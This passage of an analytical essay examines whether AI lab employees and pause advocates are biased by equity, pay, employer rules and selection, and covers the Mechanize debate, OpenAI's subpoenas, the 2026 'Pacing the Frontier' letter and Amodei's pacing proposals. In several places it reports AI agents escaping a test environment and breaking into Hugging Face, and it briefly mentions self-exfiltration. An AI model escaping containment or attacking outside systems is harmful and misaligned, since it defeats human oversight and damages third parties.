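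Nanda's doubts about feasibility are also partly circular. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told him that a ban looks impossible partly because people at the labs never say they would welcome one. Nanda doubted that a few more lab researchers speaking out would change much when scientists as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton already had and the companies' chief executives had not. Both may be right, since one more signature would probably do nothing, as in the calculation for Ruth's shares, but several hundred might change what governments think is possible.

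In the same discussion, one OpenAI employee opposed a pause because it would deny people the benefits of AI and break promises. He also expected computing hardware to accumulate during a pause, so that progress would jump when it ended. He said that advanced AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but called the odds of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades "tiny". Opposing a pause is easy to defend if the odds are that low, so a critic who suspects bias should look at how he arrived at his estimate. Another participant, who had signed the 2023 letter, had come to think it somewhat premature, because a pause would probably be short and would be more useful later, when researchers had more evidence of AI systems misbehaving and could use AI to help study the problem.

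*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Some interviewees called pause advocacy a mistake, and others said the same about supporting the leading companies. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo disclosed his conflict of interest as an OpenAI employee before giving a sceptical view of the pause debate. He objected to people who had decided that technical progress on alignment was hopeless, which he thought was unreasonable. Opponents can dispute that claim on its merits, regardless of his employment at OpenAI.

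### Leo Gao's list of pressures

In 2026 Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that safety researchers' thinking inside labs was "extremely distorted", and that people should weigh this when deciding where to work. When readers asked for examples, he listed pressures on research judgement in general. He did not mention a pause there, so how each pressure affects opinions on pausing can only be inferred.

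Gao began with the incentive to work on making models more capable, or on safety research that helps capabilities or improves a product. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but that this was probably harder now. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an earlier critique, points out that managers can assign employees to work they never signed up for. This pressure mainly affects which questions researchers study, but it could also indirectly affect their views of a pause. Researchers who spend years on problems that exist only while the company keeps releasing models may come to see those problems as what safety research is.

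Lab researchers also have little incentive to think hard about how a method that already works might eventually fail. Suppose a team trains a model to reliably refuse dangerous requests. The company can use that result, while a colleague who argues that the method would break down in a much more capable model only creates more work. Of the items on the list, this one matters most for a pause, because the case for pausing depends on methods that work now failing later. A lab could correct for this by rewarding people who find such failures, but outsiders can't easily judge how much any lab does so.

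Another pressure is the belief that making one's own company faster and more successful is good for the world. Gao thought this was especially bad at Anthropic, but he works for a competitor, so his comparison deserves some caution. The problem doesn't depend on which company is worse. If OpenAI's staff believe the world is safer with OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff believe the reverse, at least one group is wrong, and where people work seems to have influenced what they believe.

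Even so, this belief is a reason to oppose a pause by one's own company, not a pause that binds everyone. In the 2025 discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities said his work was probably good on balance because he wanted Anthropic to have more influence. He was also about 70 percent confident that a global moratorium on all AI progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement, though he would probably prefer slowing development by a factor of five or ten and keeping the option to pause. Whether he formed the belief that Gao complains about at Anthropic or before he joined, it had not turned him against a pause.

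Lab researchers also trust what they can observe much more than abstract arguments. In most engineering this is a virtue, and Gao thought some of the labs' critics could use slightly more of it. This preference works against a pause because nobody has observed an AI system taking over the world, so advocates must argue from trends, theory and smaller failures. A researcher who spends her days with models that mostly do as she asks may find those arguments remote. If the models began to behave alarmingly, the same preference would push her towards supporting a pause.

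Gao also described a subtle distortion in which people at a large company can easily justify any job by the tiny improvement it makes to something enormous, so they stop considering more ambitious plans. A researcher who makes a model with hundreds of millions of users slightly safer can point to a definite benefit. Campaigning for a treaty would probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal, which makes it harder to defend in a performance review or to believe in when discouraged. Bagiński and Buteau similarly argue that when people stay at a lab, each small compromise can look reasonable given the last one.

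The last item is that lab staff overrate what they know from the inside and dismiss work done elsewhere. A reader compared this to a warning about secret intelligence that Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave Henry Kissinger. Ellsberg said that people with access to secrets soon stop learning from anyone without it, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know. He said it takes them two or three years to discover how limited and often inaccurate the secrets are. Another participant said this matched their own experience, and that most lab employees have been at a lab for less time than that. Lab staff do know some things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave, but that knowledge is less useful for judging a treaty. An insider who forgets this could dismiss good arguments for a pause.

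Gao suggested checking his claim by looking at what typical lab employees predict wrongly. He thought they often underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarming its failures will be, and he doubted this was a coincidence. Both errors would make a pause look less urgent. But he gave no figures, and a reader objected that many people outside the labs also underestimate progress. The check would require comparing predictions made at the same time by similar people inside and outside the labs. Without that comparison, his list is an informed account of the pressures he works under, but we can't tell from it how much they shift anyone's opinion.

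Gao is also a counterexample to any simple version of the charge. He said publicly in 2025 that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed "really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to do it. Nanda pointed out that this was milder than calling for a ban, but it is still clearly not the view of someone whom OpenAI has turned against the whole idea of a pause.

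### Selection without dishonesty

A company can end up with staff who oppose a pause even if none of them is biased or afraid. Shareholders lose everything if the company goes bankrupt, and they lose no more than that if it destroys the world. A company that cared only about money would therefore treat the two outcomes as equally bad, and would risk destroying the world to avoid certain bankruptcy. Its employees presumably would not. But the company could still take that risk if it favoured hiring people who think the danger is small or who rarely object to anything, if it kept those who knew most about the danger apart from everyone else, and if each objector expected the company to replace her.

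This selection can happen without anyone planning it. A manager who hires for "culture fit" may prefer candidates who are excited about the product without ever asking about a pause. In a discussion of this argument, Gao, describing OpenAI from the inside, confirmed that selection is strong but said that much of it comes from the researchers themselves. He said that many people who worry about an AI catastrophe refuse to join, and that those who join and care a lot often become stressed and leave. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and called the circumstances complicated. Most of the others, he said, left because they felt unhappy or sidelined.

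An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1,000 people enter AI safety, 500 in favour of a pause and 500 against it. A fifth of the supporters and two-fifths of the opponents take lab jobs, so the labs start with 100 supporters and 200 opponents. Every year 30 percent of the supporters leave, as do 10 percent of the opponents. The following shares favour a pause at each point:

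| Group | For a pause | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enters the field | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| New lab staff | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Lab staff after two years | 49 | 162 | 23% |
| People outside labs after two years | 451 | 338 | 57% |

If the labs then promoted a tenth of the remaining supporters and a fifth of the remaining opponents, only about 13 percent of the new team leaders would favour a pause.

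This version of the charge doesn't accuse individual researchers of bad faith, so assurances of their sincerity don't answer it. It also explains how a lab could become more hostile to a pause without anyone there changing their mind. Elmore's advice to quit would strengthen the effect. If everyone who favours a pause left, the labs would employ only people who don't, and a later survey would give the same results as if the corruption she describes had taken place.

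Supporters of the argument have noticed that it is hard to disprove. If a study found that hiring managers ignored candidates' views on AI risk, a critic could still say that labs select indirectly, such as by favoring optimistic people. One participant compared this to hunting for witches where there are none. Gao also thought that much of what outsiders find sinister has an ordinary explanation. He said most people treat their job as a job and care about pay, pleasant colleagues and their families. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, so its leaders could hardly have kept thousands of new people in agreement about extinction even if they had tried. A large company may therefore have many staff with no considered view of a pause, and it would be a mistake to count them as opponents.

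### Silence under communications rules

Many lab employees have never said publicly what they think of a pause. Nanda explained why in his 2025 exchange with Soares. Large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if they trust those employees not to cause embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and hosts have a reason to agree because they want to interview other staff later. Technical language helps employees avoid such headlines, since "self exfiltration" is harder to sensationalise than an AI escaping from a data centre. Nanda tries to say only true things and avoids subjects where the rules would keep him from saying anything worthwhile.

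Nanda did not expect a lab to fire someone for stating an opinion. He thought an employee who used an interview to call for a ban would probably stop getting permission to give interviews, and could lose the job only by repeatedly giving them anyway. He worried more that senior people would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. That is an honest reason for keeping quiet, and it answers the charge of bad faith. But it also confirms much of Elmore's complaint, because Nanda agrees that the company's reaction limits what researchers say. He considers this a real drawback, but thinks influence inside the company justifies it.

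Soares thought researchers should not accept permission to describe their safety work in public on the condition that they never mention wanting the whole race to stop. He said they would be helping the company look responsible. He suggested that they mention that view briefly and politely at the start or end of an interview, then press the company to decide whether it would allow that. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind agreed and recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when losing the OpenAI job would not have mattered much to them. In hindsight they often could not name anything specific that had been worth fearing, so fear like that would keep people quiet even under quite permissive rules.

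A reader who wants to know what a silent employee thinks can use the ratio introduced earlier. Let F be the claim that she favours a pause, and Q the fact that she has said nothing publicly. Suppose that 90 percent of opponents say nothing, mostly because they have no public profile. If supporters felt free to speak and 60 percent of them said nothing, the ratio would be

P(Q | F) / P(Q | not F) = 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67,

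and even odds that she favours a pause would fall to 40 percent. If the rules and the fear kept 95 percent of supporters quiet, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, and the probability would rise to 51 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that silence can go from being modest evidence against support to being almost no evidence in either direction.

At the same rates, a lab with 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a pause would have 5 supporters and 10 opponents speaking publicly, and a journalist who counted them would wrongly conclude that two-thirds of the staff oppose a pause. Soares said that several elected officials had told him they noticed that lab employees warn about risk but never ask governments to stop everyone, including their own employers. Officials who conclude from this that the experts see no need to stop are reading too much into the silence.

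Nanda would be surprised if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, were willing to make that request publicly. Soares thought that a dozen respected people at one lab would be enough to make it easier for others there to speak. Several lab employees stated their support for a moratorium or a coordinated halt in the same discussion. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was publicly calling for a slowdown by September 2026. The pressure also seems to vary between companies. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium said that he regularly expressed such views at work with few social consequences, but he did not expect the same at other labs.

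## What incentives do pause advocates have?

Pause advocates also have salaries, reputations and friendships that depend partly on what they say about AI. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for twenty years would be embarrassed to decide that the danger is small, and could lose income and friends by saying so. Some opponents of a pause say that these incentives bias advocates at least as much as equity biases lab staff.

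### The argument over Mechanize's essay

In late 2025, an attack on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, started an argument about advocates' money. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that the book offers parables where it needs evidence, and that its theory makes no testable predictions about today's AI systems. They called its method closer to theology than to science. The three co-founded Mechanize, a company that helps AI labs train more capable models.

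When the essay appeared on an online forum, one reader suspected its writers of motivated reasoning because they had so much money at stake. A second reader replied that the same suspicion applies to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. This reader said that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that donations would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. The reader thought the two had a stronger financial motive than Mechanize's founders, because engineers who make AI more capable can use the same skills to make it safer, while MIRI's staff depend on people being frightened enough to donate. But the reader disliked such accusations and made this one mainly to show how easily anyone can turn them against the accuser.

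Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading labs. A lab gives its model a task there, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, and the software grades the result. The lab uses the grades as rewards during training, which makes the model better at the work. Mechanize doesn't train models itself, and it currently focuses on automating software engineering. A pause would leave its customers with much less use for new training tasks. It would probably hurt Mechanize more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which could keep selling the models they already have.

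Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* reports that investors put $9.1 million into Mechanize in April 2026, at a valuation of $500 million. If each of the three founders owned 20 percent, a figure assumed here for illustration, each would hold about $100 million on paper, and a tenfold rise in the valuation would make each of them a billionaire. According to the job site Welcome to the Jungle, all three previously worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded.

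Barnett joined the discussion and conceded the charge was more plausible against him than against Yudkowsky because he stood to gain far more. But he said that since at least 2023 he had criticised AI risk arguments and pause proposals in hundreds of comments and posts, and that he had not planned to start an AI company until shortly before he did. He also made the argument behind Ruth's $20, comparing himself to billionaires who campaign for higher taxes on themselves at almost no expected cost.

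A participant replied that this only showed that Barnett was not lying, because motivated reasoning is largely self-deception and people will give up a good deal to keep a consistent story about themselves. That is true, but Barnett's record still matters. He held his opinion before Mechanize existed, so his shares in the company cannot have caused it, though they may make it harder for him to abandon it now.

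### Pay at MIRI and at the labs

Yudkowsky's salary is high for a charity but not for the AI industry. One participant said that researchers on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with severe risks from the company's models, start at $310,000 to $460,000, plus probably another $500,000 in equity. By those figures, Soares earns much less than a new researcher there, and Yudkowsky may too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays senior researchers up to $450,000, so MIRI's pay is not unusual among AI research nonprofits either.

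Another participant thought these comparisons showed how unusual the field is. Someone who described themselves as "basically an unproductive intern" at MIRI had earned close to Soares's salary, and few charities or university departments pay anyone that much. On this view, people can earn a good living from strong opinions about AI, hopeful or frightened, but not from equally strong opinions about malaria or factory farming. Smaller advocacy groups have far fewer resources. Encode, a policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law, had three full-time employees in October 2025, and its founder was still in college.

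Ruth's opposite number shows what the critic got right about MIRI. Naomi, who is also invented, earns $100,000 at a group that campaigns for a pause. She comes to think that a pause would do more harm than good. If she says so publicly, she has a 90 percent chance of losing her job, and would need four months to find another. Her expected loss is

0.9 × $100,000 × 4/12 = $30,000.

Ruth's expected loss from calling for a pause was $20 through the share price and $20,000 through the risk to her job. Naomi has no shares, but she would lose more than Ruth by changing her mind about a pause, because her employer pays her to argue for one. Ruth could change her mind and keep working as usual, because her employer pays her to test models.

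Advocates often reply that they could earn far more at a lab. If Anthropic hired Naomi at $550,000, the estimate given earlier for its mid-level technical staff, her extra pay would cover the $30,000 within a month. But one participant pointed out that this reply applies only to people with a good chance of getting such a job. It probably applies to Soares, who was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI. An organiser who has spent ten years arranging protests would have a harder time getting hired.

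Participants disagreed about how much Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere. The critic thought he lacked the skills of even an entry-level engineer at an AI company, while others thought he could earn more than his MIRI salary as a writer. One claimed that an endorsement from him and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to a lab, and another said this was because it would attract talented people. Others called the claim close to nonsense, and one offered to bet $10,000 that Anthropic would not pay $3 billion for the endorsement. Even if it were worth that much, it would lose most of its value once people knew the lab had paid for it, so Yudkowsky could not easily profit by changing sides. Barnett thought Yudkowsky could find another job at $600,000 without much trouble, and called the claim that money drives Yudkowsky's views very weak. That concession deserves some weight, because Barnett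 would benefit if people distrusted Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky said that he had changed MIRI's mission twice and kept his job. In 2001 he told his main financial supporter, who had been paying for a rush to build advanced AI, that alignment might need work first. In the early 2020s he announced that alignment research would not finish in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. Both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show that donors would tolerate a change in the other direction. One participant expected donors to stay if Yudkowsky decided that extinction was unlikely and worked on a finer problem in alignment, but nobody has tested this.

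He also disclosed a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, received outside MIRI. He understood that it was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. The gift makes him less dependent on his salary, but it wouldn't repair his reputation if he turned out to have been wrong.

Advocates also reply that many of them held their views before anyone paid them much to do so. Yudkowsky said that he had earned little in earlier years, and even the critic agreed that his history was good evidence that money had not shaped his views. Barnett offered the same defence, and it has the same limit here. It is also less useful to someone who joined a campaign after 2023, when paid work of this kind was easier to find. The critic also counted Yudkowsky's consistency against him, saying that his core views had barely changed since about 2005 despite the success of modern AI methods.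 Someone whose views never change may be independent of donors or indifferent to evidence, and we cannot tell which from their past salaries.

### Reputations, friends and who joins

In an older forum discussion, participants debated why AI specialists in a study gave higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. One said that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger, and that people who overestimate the risk are also more likely to join the field. Another replied that many of the specialists in the study did not work on safety and had not thought much about extinction, so this could explain at most part of the gap.

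A third participant joked that AI safety would not make the top thousand career plans for anyone who wanted to be rich and famous. That is a reasonable point about why people enter the field, but the first participant plausibly replied that once they are in it, their job security and status depend on the risk being high. Another participant found status a more plausible motive than job security, since safety workers' skills are in demand elsewhere. Naomi's public standing may matter more to her than the $30,000, because a lab that hired her after she recanted could not make her former allies respect her.

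Another objection was that the incentive explanation fits too many groups. AI developers gain from playing down the danger just as safety workers gain from playing it up, and the same explanation would apply to experts on nuclear war or climate change. This is a good reason not to accept it without further evidence. A critic would need to show that safety workers' estimates of the danger rise as they depend more on alarm, or fall when they leave the field.

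Donors can add to the pressure without asking for anything. Most people who give money to prevent extinction believe it is a serious possibility, so an organisation that doubts this has to find new supporters. If those donors also own shares in Anthropic, the organisation may have reason both to sound alarmed and to avoid demanding that Anthropic stop.

Barnett thinks people overestimate the influence of money and underestimate the influence of their friends. He was defending himself, but his claim also fits what the Anthropic shareholder quoted earlier said about his own judgement. An advocate whose housemates, partner and colleagues all expect a catastrophe would risk her relationships as well as her job by changing her mind. The critic of MIRI mentioned the appeal of any belief that explains everything, especially one in which the present generation decides the fate of the world. One reader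 agreed with Gao's criticism of the labs but worried that he was telling an approving audience what it already believed.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, explained in 2023 why he was uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070. He took the risk seriously, but he distrusted long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts and saw problems in how the community forms its beliefs. He also thought that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. People who find the case for danger convincing may spend years improving it, while those who find it weak usually move on to other work. Newcomers then encounter many polished arguments for danger and few against it, whichever side is right.

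People who stay to write rebuttals often have a commercial reason to care. Barnett describes himself as one of very few people who have studied the arguments for AI risk closely and still openly work to speed up AI. If readers dismiss him because of his shares, they lose some of the most informed criticism available. They can check his essay's complaint about missing evidence against the book without trusting him.

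The field also selects its members, as the labs do. Suppose that 1,000 people study the question equally carefully. A hundred of them put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent, 300 put it at 10 percent and 600 put it at 1 percent, which makes an average of 8.6 percent. If each person's chance of joining the field equals her estimate of the risk, 50 people join from the first group, 30 from the second and 6 from the third. The average estimate inside the field is then

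(50 × 50% + 30 × 10% + 6 × 1%) / 86 = 32.6%,

while the average among those who stayed out is 6.3 percent. Selection can also lower the average outside, as a participant in the older discussion noted, because a superforecaster who found the risk alarming might already have left to work on it. The example doesn't show which average is closer to the truth, only that a confident field is weaker evidence than it looks.

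### OpenAI's questions about its critics' funding

In October 2025 OpenAI publicly questioned who was funding some of its critics, including Encode, a policy nonprofit. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his ongoing lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals.

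Kwon published the subpoena's nine requests for documents so that people could judge its purpose. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, which is openly hostile to the company, reproduces all nine. Six name Musk, and one of these is fairly narrowly limited to donations from him. Two of the six also cover contacts with Meta and with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But another request covers every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates, and another covers all documents about SB 53. Kwon said that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed the law. Calvin and Mowshowitz dispute the second claim, because OpenAI had asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already made certain federal or international safety commitments.

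Calvin answered that Musk does not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. Encode refused to hand over its private communications. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received a subpoena, although he said neither he nor his group had taken part in Musk's case. Kwon said the group had formed suddenly and asked who was paying for it. According to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston replied that it was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

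OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the San Francisco Foundation, which said it had criticised OpenAI out of concern for charitable assets, a motive unrelated to fear of AI. OpenAI later published its own account of the conflict with Musk, in which it accused him of running a smear campaign and noted that a jury had found against him. The account doesn't mention Encode or the Midas Project.

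OpenAI was entitled to ask about funding. A rival would gain from a pause that stopped only OpenAI, so secret payments from a rival to a group demanding such a pause would be a serious conflict of interest. Encode's refusal also leaves outsiders to take its word about some of its donors. But nobody has produced evidence that Musk paid either group, and a demand for every document about a state law goes far beyond that question. The disputes were about OpenAI's restructuring and a transparency law, so they are weak evidence of the motives of people who want a pause. They are better evidence of the consequences critics can face. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover his group after the news coverage, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

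### Whether the two biases cancel out

After describing how the labs distort their researchers' thinking, Gao said that LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI danger, has its own distortions in roughly the opposite direction. Since it is hard to find any environment without much distortion, he advised people to spend time in both and try to correct for both. His view is close to the tempting assumption that, if lab staff lean towards reassurance and advocates towards alarm, the truth lies about halfway between them.

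Another participant objected that this resembled the golden mean fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a position is right because it lies between two others. Anyone can appear moderate by choosing which extremes to stand between, especially if they choose from people they know. Gao replied that he was not recommending the middle in general. He wouldn't divide his time between the far left and the far right, for instance, and he thought LessWrong was much closer to sane. The other participant also guessed that the labs were the more distorted environment, but admitted that this was hard to establish or explain to outsiders.

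Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that lab researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and advocates put it at 55 percent, so that the midpoint is 30 percent. If the evidence really supports 10 percent, the midpoint is three times too high. If it supports 50 percent, the midpoint is much too low. The midpoint is right only if each side is wrong by exactly 25 points, and nothing about salaries or friendships makes that likely. There isn't even a single midpoint to choose. Forecasters often combine estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives

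√(5/95 × 55/45) ≈ 0.25,

or a probability of about 20 percent.

The two biases also often concern different questions. Ruth has most reason to underrate the case for stopping her own company, while Naomi has most reason to overrate the danger her group exists to prevent. An error about whether rivals would overtake a company that paused does not correct an error about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Gao's advice works better as a way to find mistakes. Someone who has worked in both places will have heard the objections each group rarely hears from its own members, and can weigh them one at a time.

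Pause advocates and Anthropic's shareholders are probably biased in the same direction about how fast AI will advance. The value of Anthropic's shares depends on AI becoming enormously powerful, and so does the case for funding or working at a group that warns about it. Someone who expected progress to stall within a few years would have little reason to buy the shares or join the campaign. If both camps overestimate the pace of progress, averaging their forecasts would not remove the error, and their agreement would make it look like a fact.

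## What should be made of lab staff and executives who ask for a slowdown?

In 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier labs asked the American government to prepare for a possible slowdown, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for one. Many of these people own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their requests are some evidence against the view that equity decides what lab staff say. Sceptics answer that the speakers lose little by asking and that the requests may even help their companies.

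Whether a slowdown would serve a lab's commercial interests depends partly on whether it would bind competitors. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone delays its next model by six weeks, its lead halves. If both delay by six weeks, the lead stays at three months and the lab sells the best product for six weeks longer. Executives could therefore ask for a general slowdown out of fear, greed or both, and would say much the same thing in each case. Sacrifices they have already made are better evidence of their motives than sacrifices they say they would make.

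### The July letter

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that society might need to buy time to deal with the risks. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

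A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The count later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by that evening:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
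| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Trask took the employee numbers from LinkedIn, so the shares are approximate. The Google figure is the least reliable, because some signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The shares also cover all staff, including recruiters and salespeople, so they don't show how many safety researchers signed. Mowshowitz thinks well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than 4 percent. The signatories included OpenAI's head of safety and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

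Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's, although they were waiting for a listing that would make many of them rich. If equity were the main influence on who signed, they should have been among the most reluctant. The comparison suggests that other influences can outweigh equity, at least when the request is this mild. It doesn't show that equity has no influence, because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI and its chief executive signed too.

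Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of those companies who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer, which is not what critics mean when they ask lab staff to speak out. Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

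People with different views of a pause could sign, because building tools commits nobody to using them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more transparency about how companies train their models and use them internally. He also wanted the capacity to verify an international agreement, though he added that the world might never need that capacity. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Leo Gao wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow down if it was to survive, while another OpenAI signatory was against stopping. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". A signature is therefore good evidence that someone worries about the pace of AI, but weak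 evidence that they support a pause.

Nate Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it still understated the danger. He objected to its opening about AI's benefits. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in a similar way. Mowshowitz shared some of these complaints but thought the letter needed soft wording to get so many signatures.

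Signing this letter probably put little of the signers' money at risk. In 2025 Neel Nanda doubted that more than 50 lab employees would publicly ask for a ban on building superintelligence. More than 1,000 lab employees, including Nanda, signed this letter on its first day, but it asked for much less. They would lose money only if governments built the tools it asked for and used them to slow development, and investors then marked down the labs' shares. Tools that bound every company would also protect each of them from being overtaken while it slowed down.

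### Coxon's lost shares and Thomas's offer

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter and announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months; staff there must stay for six before any equity vests. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still held equity in OpenAI.

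Coxon gave up money by leaving when he did. If he had stayed two more months, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic listed. As an invented example, suppose his grant was worth $2 million and vested evenly over four years. He lost $250,000 by not waiting for the six-month vesting date. The other $1.75 million would have required staying until 2030, and anyone who leaves early loses the shares that haven't vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had been prepared to lose shares that were already his. The other researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years first, and Mills presumes that their stock had vested.

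Coxon's OpenAI shares complicate his claim to have nothing to gain. If alarming statements about powerful AI raise the value of AI companies, as some sceptics believe, his statement could have raised the value of his stake. But he also accused OpenAI of recklessness by name, which would be a strange way to promote it. According to WYSO, he wrote that week that he was optimistic about coordination and that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable. Such an agreement would probably lower the value of the shares he kept. His remaining financial interest therefore mostly conflicts with his request, which makes a mercenary motive less likely.

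His post received more than 115 million views, so he also gained a public standing that he could use in a later career, but this came after he resigned and he could hardly have counted on it. His short time at Anthropic is a better reason for caution. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure would lead it to do. That admission makes him more believable, but it also means he was forecasting how a company would respond to competition, which outsiders can do too.

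Some colleagues supported him without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger gave up nothing by posting this, but he took some risk by embarrassing his employer while it was preparing to sell shares.

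Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in the same week that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times. He has only said he would bear this cost, and nobody can hold him to it because nobody can offer him that trade.

The trade is also easier to accept than it sounds. Suppose that Thomas owned $44 million of equity, the company's average, and that he meant one percentage point for all 8 billion people alive. He would be paying

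$44,000,000 / (0.01 × 8,000,000,000) = $0.55

for each life saved in expectation. Anyone who cares even slightly about strangers should take that offer. Real choices come with much worse odds. If giving up the shares raised the chance of survival by only one in ten million, he would be paying $55,000 for each life. He might well accept that too, but his post doesn't tell us. It is still a fair reply to anyone who thinks that safety staff would knowingly trade human survival for money, though few serious critics claim this. Motivated reasoning would affect how much Thomas thought a pause improved the odds, and he could make his offer sincerely while getting that estimate wrong.

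### What Amodei and Altman offered in September

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

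Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would let independent evaluators work inside it with nearly the access of an employee. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require the government to waive antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These agreements might range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did.

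Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others check Anthropic's work is different from slowing it down, and that every step that would slow the company depended on someone else. Inspection does carry a risk for Anthropic, because the evaluators would be free to publish unfavourable findings and the company could remove only sensitive information, but it doesn't delay any models.

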